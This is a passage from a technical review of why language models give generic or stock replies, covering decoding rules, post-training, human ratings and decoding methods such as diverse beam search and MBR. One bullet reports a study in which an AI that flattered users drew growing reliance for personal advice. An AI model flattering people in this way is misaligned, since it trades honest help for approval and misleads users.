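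When one answer is this probable, the decoding rule makes little difference. If "oak" has a probability of 0.95, plain sampling returns it 95% of the time and greedy search 100% of the time. The rule still matters for models with more varied answers. Parikh repeated the requests at temperature 0 and found that the answers from WizardLM-2, one of the most unusual models under sampling, became about four times as common among the other models as they had been under sampling. Only 58 of the 105 services applied the temperature setting, so the experiment couldn't test this for every model.

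Reasoning before the answer also reduced variety. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Decoding studies rarely control for this setting, even though it changes the text the model conditions its answer on.

### Where in training the similarity appears

Several open models come with copies saved after each stage of training, so researchers can see when their answers become alike. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference training and reinforcement learning. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) repeated Jiang and colleagues' procedure on such copies of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests, and the later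 stages raised it only modestly.

Parikh's one-word test showed a similar pattern. The table gives the share of each model's answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Model | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
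| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The first step exaggerates the change, because a base model, which has had no post-training, often continues the text instead of answering. Parikh therefore examined the probabilities that the base models gave to the roughly six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning did not raise this share.

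Fortier and colleagues reached the same conclusion by changing only the prompt. They had base models complete the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and the images varied widely, from rubber bands to worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the text, 87% of Llama 3.1's completions used a river, and 85% of OLMo 3's used a thief. The parameters were the same in both conditions, so the preference for these images must have been present before post-training. Preferences were weaker for other topics, with no image above 34% for hope.

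Fortier and colleagues also tried to teach Llama 3.1 new metaphors during fine-tuning. A single example of the metaphor the model already favoured raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. A single example of an implausible metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. They conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify similarity but not introduce it. That is too strong, since the model learned an implausible metaphor for time after five to seven repetitions. Their fine-tuning set also had only about a thousand examples, far fewer than commercial models get.

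"Serendipity" is another exception. Before post-training, OLMo 3.1 32B never produced it in 199 attempts to pick a word. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the model's most common answer, at 14%, and the later stages reduced this to 2%.

Post-training can also preserve much of the variety. DeepSeek released two models, v3-0324 and v3.2, that descend from the same base model. Under the same settings, v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7. The two share their architecture and original pretraining almost entirely, so later training must account for most of the difference. Much of it was in how widely v3.2 spread its probability, because the two models' scores moved closer together under greedy decoding. (Preference data may favour typical text, but these two models can't test that explanation on their own.)

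### Models against their own training data

Pretraining itself could make a model's text less varied than its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) tested three families of decoder-only models whose training data are public. They took a few tokens from the data as a prefix x, had the model continue it by two to four tokens, and compared the result with the real continuation y.

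Their measure starts from two tables of similarities. One table, K_X, compares every prefix with every other prefix. The second, K_XY, multiplies each of these values by the similarity of the two continuations. With n examples, the measure is

H(Y | X) = H(K_XY / n) − H(K_X / n), where H(A) = −Tr(A log A)

H is the von Neumann entropy, which is higher when the examples differ more. If every prefix had the same continuation, the two tables would be identical and the difference would be zero. Wu and Farnia report exp(H(Y | X)), which they interpret as an effective number of distinguishable outputs, so a constant output scores 1. The table shows how far each model fell short of its training data.

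| Model family | Training data | Gap, greedy search | Gap, top-p | Gap, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.58 | 119.70 | 51.27 | 41.27 |
| Pythia | 262.55 | 86.16 | 30.31 | 20.76 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.01 | 80.65 | 30.39 | 21.51 |

Switching from greedy search to plain sampling closed about two thirds of OLMo's gap and about three quarters of the other models' gaps. Decoding therefore reduced variety more than the models did in this experiment. Plain sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so the remaining gap of 41.27 must come from the model.

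The measure is relevant to generic output because its score falls when a model gives similar inputs the same continuation. Greedy search always gives a prefix the same continuation, so ordinary conditional entropy would be zero and the effective number would be 1. OLMo's greedy output scored about 219 because the measure also includes differences between the continuations of similar prefixes. However, two to four tokens are too few to show whether a complete answer would be generic.

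This result and Eikema and Aziz's finding that samples from translation models generally matched human text in length and word frequencies can both be true. A model can use each word about as often as people do and still combine the words in fewer ways. Translation also leaves a model less freedom than continuing three words of web text does.

### Why raising the temperature doesn't restore variety

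A user who wants more varied answers can raise the temperature, but this also makes nonsense more likely. Suppose a model has two good next tokens, A with a probability of 0.90 and B with 0.05, and the remaining 0.05 is split equally among 1,000 bad tokens. At temperature 2, A falls to 0.12 and the bad tokens rise to a total of 0.86. B also falls, to 0.03, so the higher temperature makes the alternative good token less likely.

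*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in 14 language models. It defines validity as the total probability of acceptable outputs. Diversity is exp(H) divided by the number of acceptable outputs, where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over those outputs alone. If the task is to name an American state, a model that outputs each of the 50 states equally often has a diversity of 1, and one that always outputs "Texas" has a diversity of 1/50.

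They distinguish two faults in the probabilities. In the example with A and B, the good tokens rank first but A has far too much probability, which they call a failure of shape calibration. Top-k sampling with k = 2 removes all the bad tokens, and a temperature of 2 then gives B a probability of 0.19. The other fault, a failure of order calibration, occurs when bad tokens rank above good ones. If a bad token is third and a good one fourth, any cut-off that keeps the good token also keeps the bad one.

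Only the first fault appeared when Llama 3.1 8B was asked for a random state. A cut-off set from the number of valid tokens at each step, without information about which tokens were valid, reached perfect validity and diversity when combined with temperature. Ordinary top-k, top-p and min-p sampling fell short because their cut-offs only approximated where the valid tokens ended. For random digits, even the cut-off based on the true number of valid tokens fell short.

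To look for the second fault in open-ended text, the researchers had a language model judge which next tokens could lead to an acceptable answer. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the ranking. The researchers then sampled only from the valid tokens for the first two steps and continued normally. This raised the diversity of meaning to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k settings and 0.25 for the best top-p settings, with at least 80% of the outputs valid in each case. The model's distribution therefore contained acceptable alternatives that a rule based only on rank could not pick out.

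Small losses of diversity compound over a long answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if token probabilities fall geometrically with rank and valid tokens rank above invalid ones, diversity shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that offer a choice. As the permitted share of invalid text approaches zero, their upper bound on diversity comes close to halving at each such step, so ten steps would leave at most about a thousandth of the possible diversity. Real distributions have a longer tail than the proof assumes, so it describes the mechanism better than it predicts how much diversity a particular model loses.

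### Model size

Larger models have not been consistently more varied or more specific. In Wiher and colleagues' story test with top-p sampling, GPT-2 medium got stuck in 5.7% of stories and GPT-2 small in 15.9%. With a beam of 10, the figures were 88.0% and 95.7%. BlenderBot improved between 90 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The 9.4-billion-parameter version predicted text better than the 2.7-billion-parameter one, but people preferred the smaller model in 56% of direct comparisons.

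Size made only a modest difference in the newer studies too. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that larger models ranked valid tokens slightly better overall, but did not reliably keep more of them when the cut-off was strict enough to exclude most invalid ones. In Parikh's census, the most common answer's share averaged 64% among 87 models from major laboratories and 56% among 18 others, most of them small or tuned to play a character. The major laboratories also do more post-training, so this difference can't be attributed to size.

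### Combinations that remain untested

The evidence is consistent with training shaping how a model spreads probability across replies, and decoding determining how much of that variety appears in the output. Sampling avoids most stock phrases when the probability is spread over many specific replies, but it makes little difference when a single answer has nearly all of it. Post-training has concentrated the probability on fewer answers in many models, which would explain why sampling does less to prevent similar outputs than it did in 2019.

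Generic output does not require an encoder, since the CT systems that repeated one normal report mostly had decoder-only language models. Architecture could still affect how often it occurs. Researchers could test this by comparing T5Gemma 2 with the decoder-only Gemma 3, because T5Gemma 2 started from Gemma 3's parameters. They could give both models the same further training and use the same decoding rules. None of the experiments above includes such a pair.

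Another gap is how current chat models behave under wide beams. Jiang and colleagues sampled, and Parikh sampled and then requested greedy decoding. Furniturewala and colleagues used beams of up to 8 on the post-trained version of Llama 3, but they measured how closely its replies matched human ones, not whether the replies were generic. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the single most probable responses of two LLaMA models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but those models date from 2023. A current chat model's most probable reply to an ordinary message might be a stock phrase, an empty string, or the answer that sampling already gives.

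The newer studies also mostly compare answers to the same request. To measure generic output, researchers would have to send each model thousands of unrelated messages and count how often it gives the same reply or uses the same sentence in different replies. Borgeaud and Emerson did this for captions and Maye-Lasserre and colleagues for CT reports, and the same count would work for a chatbot under any decoding rule.

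## How people judge generic outputs

A person who rates a single reply can't see how often the system gives the same reply to other messages. Human ratings can therefore favour stock phrases, for much the same reason as overlap metrics do. Let h(x, y) be the average rating that people give to the reply y to a message x. If a system answers x with y(x), its score is

E[h(x, y(x))]

where E is the average over messages. Nothing in this formula lowers the score when the system repeats itself. Suppose people rate "I don't know" at 3 out of 5 whatever the message, and rate a system's specific replies at 2.8 on average because some of them make no sense. The system could then raise its score by replying "I don't know" to everyone.

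How people rate a stock phrase depends on what they are asked to judge. "I don't know" is always fluent and makes sense after most questions, but it has little to do with the message and is seldom useful.

### Sensible but not specific

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) describes how Google tested its chatbot Meena with a method that separates some of these qualities. Raters first judge whether a reply makes sense in the conversation. If it does, they judge whether it is specific to what the other person said. After "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. A reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific. The final score is the average of the percentage of replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific.

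To show why the first question isn't enough, the researchers built GenericBot, which replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. The table compares it with DialoGPT and with people on a fixed set of messages.

| Replies from | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| People | 94% | 69% | 82% |

If raters had answered only the first question, GenericBot would have beaten DialoGPT, a real system, by 70 to 62. With a weight of w on the second question, specificity, and 1 − w on the first, GenericBot scores 70 × (1 − w) and DialoGPT scores 62 × (1 − w) + 39 × w, so DialoGPT is ahead only when w is above 8/47, or about 17%.

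Averaging the two percentages gives a system half of its sensibleness score even if it is never specific, so GenericBot's 35% is the lowest average possible at its level of sensibleness. A reply that makes no sense also counts as unspecific, so a system's specificity can't exceed its sensibleness. Taking the lower percentage instead of the average would give GenericBot 0% and DialoGPT 39%.

The share of replies that were sensible but unspecific (the first column minus the second) was 25% for people, 23% for DialoGPT and 70% for GenericBot. Google's *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (2020) describes chatbots as using "I don't know" much more often than people do, because it fits many inputs. In this test, however, DialoGPT gave sensible but unspecific replies about as often as people did, and its main fault was replies that made no sense.

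Neither question covers usefulness or truth. "I'm 214 years old" is a specific reply to "How old are you?", and a rater who knows nothing about the speaker might accept a false age as easily as a true one.

### Fluent, adequate or interesting

Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, asked raters three yes-or-no questions about fluency, adequacy and interest. They trained a recurrent encoder-decoder on film subtitles and used 100 lines of film dialogue as the messages it replied to. Each decoding method produced ten replies per message, and three people rated each reply. The table gives the share of positive ratings.

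| Replies | Fluent | Adequate | Interesting | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reply from the film | 80% | 73% | 64% | – |
| Beam of 10 | 95% | 62% | 34% | 0.45 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 10 | 75% | 42% | 39% | 0.80 |
| Plain sampling | 55% | 30% | 39% | 0.87 |

Beam search beat the human replies on fluency but came second on adequacy and last on interest. For the line "Look, nobody knows we did it", beam search's replies included "What do you mean?" and "I don't know what to say". If judges had rated only fluency, such replies would have ranked above the scriptwriter's.

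Sampling scored only five percentage points higher than beam search on interest, while human replies scored 30 points higher. Ippolito and colleagues found no relationship between how varied the replies were and how interesting people found them, though they had expected one. They suspect that measures like distinct-n don't capture what people find interesting. The quality of the samples is another likely reason, since people rated nearly half of the plain samples as not fluent. One of them was "We didn't have a plan I engineered a policy".

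Distinct-2 in this table covers the ten replies to a single message, so it measures how varied those replies are, not how generic. Many of the beam-search replies in the example are stock phrases, but the study doesn't count them.

### Quality rises with probability, then falls

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, studied how people's ratings change with a text's probability. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to generate 100 continuations of equal length for a given opening, ranging from very improbable to very probable. Crowdworkers rated each continuation on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Only about a quarter of the workers passed the qualifying test, which used five sample continuations.

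The ratings rose with probability up to a turning point and then fell, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap. They plot the turning point but don't give its value, which would depend on the model and the length of the text. The graph covers log-probabilities from about −225 to −25. If these continuations had 30 tokens, like those in the rest of the study, that range is about −7.5 to −0.8 per token.

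All the continuations had the same length, so the fall can't come from empty or very short outputs, as it did in Stahlberg and Byrne's translation experiment. It also isn't direct evidence that people dislike stock phrases, because raters may have been reacting to loops. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues found that the most probable long texts from GPT-2 tend to be loops, and a rater can spot a loop in a single text. Zhang and colleagues wrote in the 2020 version of *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* that they did not examine the causes.

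Their second experiment compared temperature, top-k and top-p sampling at several settings each, using more than 38,000 paired ratings. Plain sampling produced the most varied text and received the lowest ratings. At the same high entropy, the three rules were about equally good. They differed only when entropy was low, with top-p best, followed by top-k and then temperature. Comparing two decoding rules can therefore be misleading if one produces more varied text than the other.

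Like the formula at the start of this section, these ratings don't measure variety. Zhang and colleagues define a system's quality as the average rating of its outputs, and they note that someone who cares only about quality should always return the single best-rated text, so they measure variety separately. They give the example of "I don't know", which is a reasonable remark in a normal conversation, but a chatbot that never says anything else is a poor conversation partner.

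### Ratings of whole conversations

A rater who takes part in a conversation is more likely to notice repetition. Kulikov and Miller (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, had people chat with an encoder-decoder for at least five turns and score the conversation from 1 to 4. The model was trained on the same conversations as the ConvAI2 contest systems.

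The researchers compared greedy search, beam search with a beam of 5, and their own method, iterative beam search. Their method runs beam search 15 times, bars each run from the unfinished texts that earlier runs explored, and returns the most probable result. Some of the 41 raters were more generous than others, so the researchers also estimated and corrected for each rater's bias. Each row of the table is based on about 50 conversations.

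| Replies | Log-probability | Raw score | Corrected score | Bad exchanges, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | −9.66 | 2.56 | 2.30 ± 0.24 | 54% |
| Beam of 5 | −7.26 | 2.67 | 2.70 ± 0.27 | 27% |
| Iterative beam search | −5.95 | 2.80 | 2.67 ± 0.23 | 32% |
| People | −42.95 | 3.62 | 3.37 ± 0.22 | 4% |

Iterative beam search found the most probable replies and had by far the most varied candidates, with a distinct-2 of 0.41 against 0.12 for ordinary beam search. Kulikov and Miller stress that people still didn't rate it best. That is true of the corrected scores, but the difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty, and iterative beam search came first on the raw scores. It is safer to conclude that people couldn't tell the two methods apart. The variety of the candidates could hardly have helped, because people saw only the chosen replies, which were about equally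 varied for both methods (0.68 and 0.69).

Greedy search did clearly worse than either beam method. Kulikov and Miller attribute this solely to the search algorithm. However, both beam methods used a length correction and a rule against repeating word sequences within a reply, and greedy search apparently had neither. In one conversation, greedy search produced "I love hiking, I love hiking, I love hiking", which the rule would have blocked.

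People rated the human replies highest, yet the model gave them far lower probability than any of its own. Length may explain some of that gap, since the probabilities are for whole replies. Even so, searching for more probable replies moves away from the kind of text people rated best. Among the model's own replies, higher probability did not lower ratings here, perhaps because a beam of 5 is narrow. In preliminary tests, smaller beams had worked better than larger ones.

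### One reply or weeks of use

Even a whole conversation may be too short to reveal a pattern. The basic version of Meena repeated itself across turns towards the end of about a third of its chats. Repetition is even harder to notice when it occurs only across conversations. "Oak" is a good reply to "Name a tree", and a rater who sees it once has no reason to mark it down. When Parikh removed the one-word limit from the requests, the models still named "oak" first in 95% of their replies.

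In a more realistic example, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026, *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*) collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people in distress. Three language models wrote some of the replies, and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote the rest. Another 500 people rated the replies for empathy without knowing who had written them. The models' replies averaged 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5, and the human writers' replies averaged 3.71.

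The researchers then divided each reply into ten "tactics", such as giving advice or restating the problem, and looked for a common order. A typical model reply may start with a phrase like "I'm so sorry to hear that". It restates the problem and reassures the writer that their feelings are normal, then moves on to advice and information, often with some encouragement in between. This template matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. On another 1,000 posts, it matched 60% to 83% of the replies from three newer models, but only 6.4% of top-rated comments by Reddit users.

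The comparison can't prove that people are as varied as it makes them look. The researchers built the template partly to fit the models, which all had the same instructions. A comment that opens with the writer's own experience can't match the template, and 68% of the Reddit comments included such an experience somewhere. Reddit users could have their own template, which nobody looked for. It is also unclear whether the template causes the high ratings, because the study compares ratings by writer, not by how well a reply fits the template.

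These replies are less generic than "I don't know". Nearly all of them restate the problem in the post, so they wouldn't fit a different post. But the same sequence of steps recurs across replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the sequence after several interactions, but they didn't test this. Each rater read only four to eight replies, from a mix of people and models.

Few studies have followed people over longer periods. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did so in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made some versions warm and eager to build a relationship, and others cold and formal. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on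 a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to four points. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between warm and cold versions throughout the month.

Ratings of the same conversations therefore led to different conclusions for engagement and helpfulness, and only the engagement result depended on how long people had used the system. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which companies typically use for training, overestimate how much people will later approve of a warm style. Their experiment varied warmth, though, so it doesn't show that people tire of generic text.

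Other studies of longer use point in several directions:

- In interviews about a chatbot for sleep problems, reported in *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025), users described their curiosity fading and the recommendations coming to feel repetitive. This is the closest to a direct complaint about templated text, but it comes without counts.
- After the trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 14 of 65 people kept using the chatbot, while 40 of 65 in the control group kept playing word games. The chatbot may simply have been less fun.
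- *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compares five days of friendly chat with five days of keeping a journal. Trust in AI was almost the same after both (3.30 and 3.25), although people saw the technology as more empathic after the chats.
- Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found growing use instead. Over three weeks with an AI that flattered them, people became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

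Most people in that last study preferred the flattering style because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. People can also rate one source's replies higher but choose another source, as the title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* indicates. None of these studies isolates the effect of generic text. That would take a trial that gives one group varied replies and another group templated replies of equal quality for several weeks.

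### When a safe reply is the right one

A quarter of the human replies in the Meena test were sensible but not specific, so a system that never gave such replies would be less like a person. Kulikov and Miller print a conversation in which someone mentions that their father died when they were little, and the model replies, "I'm sorry to hear that". The person gave the conversation the top score, although the reply would fit many other messages. A more original reply could easily have been worse.

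In translation, the safe choice is usually the conventional wording, which still depends entirely on the source sentence. A reader who needs only one good translation doesn't benefit from having several. Ippolito and colleagues suggest that beam search may suit translation because mistakes there can do more damage. Zhang and colleagues put accuracy first and consider alternative translations useful only if they are also correct.

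Admitting ignorance can also be better than guessing. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and "I don't know" is worth 0. If the best available answer is correct with probability p, answering is worth p − c × (1 − p) on average, so it is better than "I don't know" only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a quiz deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one, the threshold is 0.5. For a question about the dose of a medicine, where a wrong answer might do nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 0.9. An answer with p = 0.7 is therefore worth giving in the quiz but not for the medicine question.

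An argmax decoder doesn't make this calculation. It can output "I don't know" merely because there are many other good replies, as with "Not much" in the earlier example, so the phrase isn't evidence that the model has a reason for doubt.

### Telling caution from text that ignores the input

Whether "I don't know" is justified depends on the question, so its overall frequency is not enough to judge a system. The table shows how often three invented systems reply "I don't know" to 50 questions they have the information to answer and to 50 they don't.

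| System | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 80 points |
| Random | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0 points |
| Constant | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 points |

The cautious and random systems use the phrase equally often. A rater who saw only the unanswerable questions would also approve of the constant system, because it is always right on those. The difference in rates between the two columns distinguishes the cautious system from the other two, because a system that ignores the input has the same expected rate in both.

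A system could still pass this test by reacting to superficial cues, for instance if most of the unanswerable questions began with "Will". Pairs of inputs make a stricter test. The question "How old is she?" can follow a passage that gives the woman's age or the same passage with the age removed. A system whose caution is justified gives the age in the first case and answers "I don't know" in the second. Lotfinia and colleagues' exchange of X-rays works on the same principle. Human ratings can reflect the result only if the raters see both replies and both passages.

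Routine replies need a different comparison, because "I'm sorry to hear that" is neither correct nor incorrect. Researchers can compare how often people and the system use the phrase after the same messages. If people offer sympathy after bad news and almost never after a question about opening hours, the system should do the same. Matching the overall rate isn't enough, since the system could still use the phrase after the wrong messages.

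## Methods that steer outputs away from stock phrases

Blocking the exact string "I don't know" would help little, because the model may produce "I don't know, sir" instead. Setting a minimum length or using top-p sampling avoids more stock phrases, but neither method accounts for whether a reply would suit many other messages.

### Comparing a reply with its general probability

Li and colleagues proposed such a check in 2015. It compares the probability of a reply y after the message x with p(y), the reply's probability across all messages. The difference between the two logarithms is the mutual information of the message and the reply:

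log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

The two sides are equal because p(x, y) = p(y | x) × p(x). The value is positive if the message makes the reply more probable than usual. With a weight λ on the second term, the decoder chooses

y* = argmax over y of [log p(y | x) − λ × log p(y)]

At λ = 0 this is ordinary argmax decoding. The table applies the formula to "What did you do today?", with invented probabilities.

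| Reply | p(y given x) | p(y) | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not much | 0.05 | 0.01 | −3.00 | −0.69 | 1.61 |
| I took my son to the dentist | 0.004 | 0.00001 | −5.52 | 0.24 | 5.99 |
| Dentist my took son | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | −20.72 | −6.91 | 6.91 |

"Not much" scores highest at λ = 0, but the reply about the dentist scores higher once λ exceeds 0.37. The message makes "Not much" only five times as probable as usual and the dentist reply 400 times as probable.

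The subtraction also counteracts the splitting of probability among different wordings of the same reply. If a specific reply has ten equally common wordings, each gets a tenth of the reply's total probability, both after this message and in general. These two reductions cancel at λ = 1 and partly cancel at smaller values.

The last row shows the main fault of this version, that it can favor garbled replies. Such a reply has a tiny general probability, so subtracting its logarithm adds a large bonus. Li and colleagues expected a λ below 1 to prevent this, but their decoder still tended to pick ungrammatical replies. They solved the problem by applying the penalty only to the first few words. The early words largely determine the rest of a reply, and the errors mostly came later, where the message had less influence on the model.

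Their second version avoids p(y) altogether. By Bayes' theorem, log p(y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(x | y). Substituting this into the formula, and dropping log p(x) because it is the same for every reply, gives

y* = argmax over y of [(1 − λ) × log p(y | x) + λ × log p(x | y)]

The new term measures how easily someone could guess the message from the reply. In the example, the question is 80 times as probable given the dentist reply as it is given "Not much". A second model, trained on the same conversations with messages and replies swapped, estimates the probability of the message given the reply.

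That model can score only complete replies, so it can't guide the search word by word. Li and colleagues therefore produced a long list of candidates with ordinary beam search and reranked them. Reranking keeps most outputs grammatical, but it can't choose a specific reply that isn't on the list.

The table compares both versions with ordinary beam search.

| Method | BLEU, Twitter | Distinct-2, Twitter | BLEU, films | Distinct-2, films |
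|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 200 | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.014 |
| Penalty on general probability | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| Reranking with the reversed model | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.030 |

Reranking worked better on Twitter, and the direct penalty worked better on film dialogue. Li and colleagues suggest that the candidate lists for film dialogue were too dull for reranking to help much.

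The higher BLEU scores are weaker evidence than they look. Both versions included a length bonus, which the baseline apparently lacked, and the researchers tuned the weights to maximise BLEU on development data, so some of the gain may come from replies of a better length. If the references had been duller than those in the Twitter set, the same tuning might have resulted in a λ close to zero.

People also slightly preferred the reranked replies. Five judges compared each pair of replies to 1,000 Twitter messages, and reranking had an average advantage of 0.11 over the wide beam (95% interval 0.07 to 0.14) and 0.08 over greedy search. The judges were told to prefer more specific replies, so this shows that reranking made replies more specific, not that users would have liked them better. In a separate test without that instruction, the reranked replies averaged 3.84 out of 5, but the judges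 rated no other system for comparison.

Variety alone didn't make people prefer a system. The older phrase-based system had a higher distinct-2 than any of these methods, but people preferred reranking by 0.29.

Mutual information doesn't measure whether a specific reply is true. When it was used to choose replies, the top answers to "What is your name?" included "Blue!", "Peter" and "Tyler", and one of the candidates for "How old are you?" was "Long". The method also requires a second model and either a long list of candidates or a modified search, although in one comparison, reducing the beam from 200 to 20 lowered BLEU only from 5.90 to 5.76.

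### More varied candidate lists

Reranking works better if the candidates differ. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation*, changed beam search to keep continuations of one partial output from filling the beam. At each step, they rank the possible next words for each partial output and subtract a penalty proportional to rank from each continuation's score. The best continuation of a weaker partial output can then beat the third or fourth continuation of a stronger one.

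They trained a dialogue model on film subtitles and used a beam of 10. For one message, all five candidates they print from ordinary beam search began with "If you want to fight, you must go to the". The penalty raised BLEU from 1.30 to 1.42 without mutual information reranking and from 1.88 to 2.21 with it. Where the reference reply had more than 16 words, the penalty raised BLEU from 1.17 to 1.68 with reranking. Most of the total gain came from mutual information, since reranking the ordinary list raised BLEU from 1.30 to 1.88.

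Another version learns how large the penalty should be for each message. Judges preferred its replies to those of ordinary beam search in 62% of comparisons and preferred beam search's replies in 16%, with the rest tied. These judges, too, were told to prefer specific replies.

Diverse beam search, from Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, divides the beam into groups. At every step, the first group runs ordinary beam search. The second group then does the same, but with a penalty on each word that the first group has just chosen. The third group avoids the choices of the first two, and so on. In the simplest form, a candidate's score is

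log-probability of the text so far − penalty × number of times earlier groups chose the same word at this step

In the dinner invitation example from the first section, the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "I" 0.30 and "Sorry" 0.15. Suppose there are three groups of one text each and the penalty is 1.

1. The first group picks "Yes", with a log-probability of −0.92.
2. For the second group, "Yes" falls to −1.92, so it picks "I", at −1.20.
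3. For the third group, "Yes" is at −1.92 and "I" at −2.20, so it picks "Sorry", at −1.90.

With a penalty of 0.5, the third group would pick "Yes" again, since the word's score would be −1.42. The group could still diverge from the first group at the next word. A penalty that is too large forces bad choices. With five groups and a penalty of 3, the last group would start its reply with "Blue". Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values from 0.2 to 0.8 worked for most tasks and that excessive values produced ungrammatical text.

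Tests of the method used 20 candidates per input. The table gives the score of the most probable candidate and the score of the best candidate, identified using the references. SPICE is a captioning metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions.

| Task and metric | Beam search, top | Diverse, top | Beam search, best of 20 | Diverse, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
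| COCO captions, SPICE | 16.27 | 16.78 | 27.34 | 28.09 |
| Questions about photographs, SPICE | 15.17 | 16.49 | 26.74 | 27.94 |
| English–French translation, BLEU | 13.52 | 13.69 | 18.44 | 18.77 |

The gains were small, although the caption lists contained more than twice as many distinct four-word sequences. The researchers' own version of mutual-information decoding reached a top score of 16.74 on captions, almost as high as diverse beam search.

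People preferred captions from diverse beam search to those from ordinary beam search about 60% of the time. For simple photographs, such as a close-up of a cat, the split was even, but for the most complex ones people preferred diverse beam search about 84% of the time. A complex scene allows more good captions, so ordinary beam search misses more of them.

Both methods address near-duplicates in the beam and take about as long as ordinary beam search. Neither penalises generic text, and they can even recover a stock phrase that ordinary beam search would have missed. In the earlier example, ten beginnings such as "I took", each with a probability of 0.08, filled a beam of 10 and pushed out "Not much". With a penalty of 0.5 per rank, the second of those beginnings scores −2.53 − 1.00 = −3.53 and "Not much" scores −3.00 − 0.50 = −3.50. "Not much" therefore stays in the beam, and a decoder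 that picks the most probable reply at the end will return it.

On one set of photographs, diverse beam search found more probable captions than ordinary beam search did (an average log-probability of −6.53, against −6.91). More varied lists are therefore most useful when the final choice is based on something other than probability.

### Choosing the most central sample

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding doesn't look for the most probable output at all. It draws n samples from the model, compares each with all the others, and returns the one that is most similar to the rest on average:

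y* = argmax over samples c of (1/n) × [u(c, y₁) + u(c, y₂) + … + u(c, yₙ)]

Here u is a similarity measure, usually a metric such as BLEU or METEOR. The formula is the expected-score formula from the section on overlap metrics, with the model's own samples in place of human references.

The table shows four invented samples for one sentence, with word F1 as the similarity measure. It leaves out each sample's comparison with itself.

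| Sample | F1 with the other samples | Average |
|---|---|---|
| the meeting starts at nine | 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.53 |
| the meeting begins at nine | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.47 |
| the meeting starts at noon | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.47 |
| (empty) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The empty translation ranks last, even if it is the mode, because it has nothing in common with the others. The translation with the wrong time also loses, because the others don't contain that time. Similar translations add to each other's scores, so MBR decoding addresses the problem that argmax decoding has when probability is split among them.

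A freak output can win only if it is very common. Suppose it makes up a share q of the samples and shares nothing with the rest, which have an average similarity of s to one another. The freak output scores q and a normal one scores about (1 − q) × s, so the freak output wins only when

q > s / (1 + s)

With s = 0.5, it would have to make up more than a third of the samples, however many good translations there are. For an argmax decoder, the share needed shrinks as the number of good translations grows.

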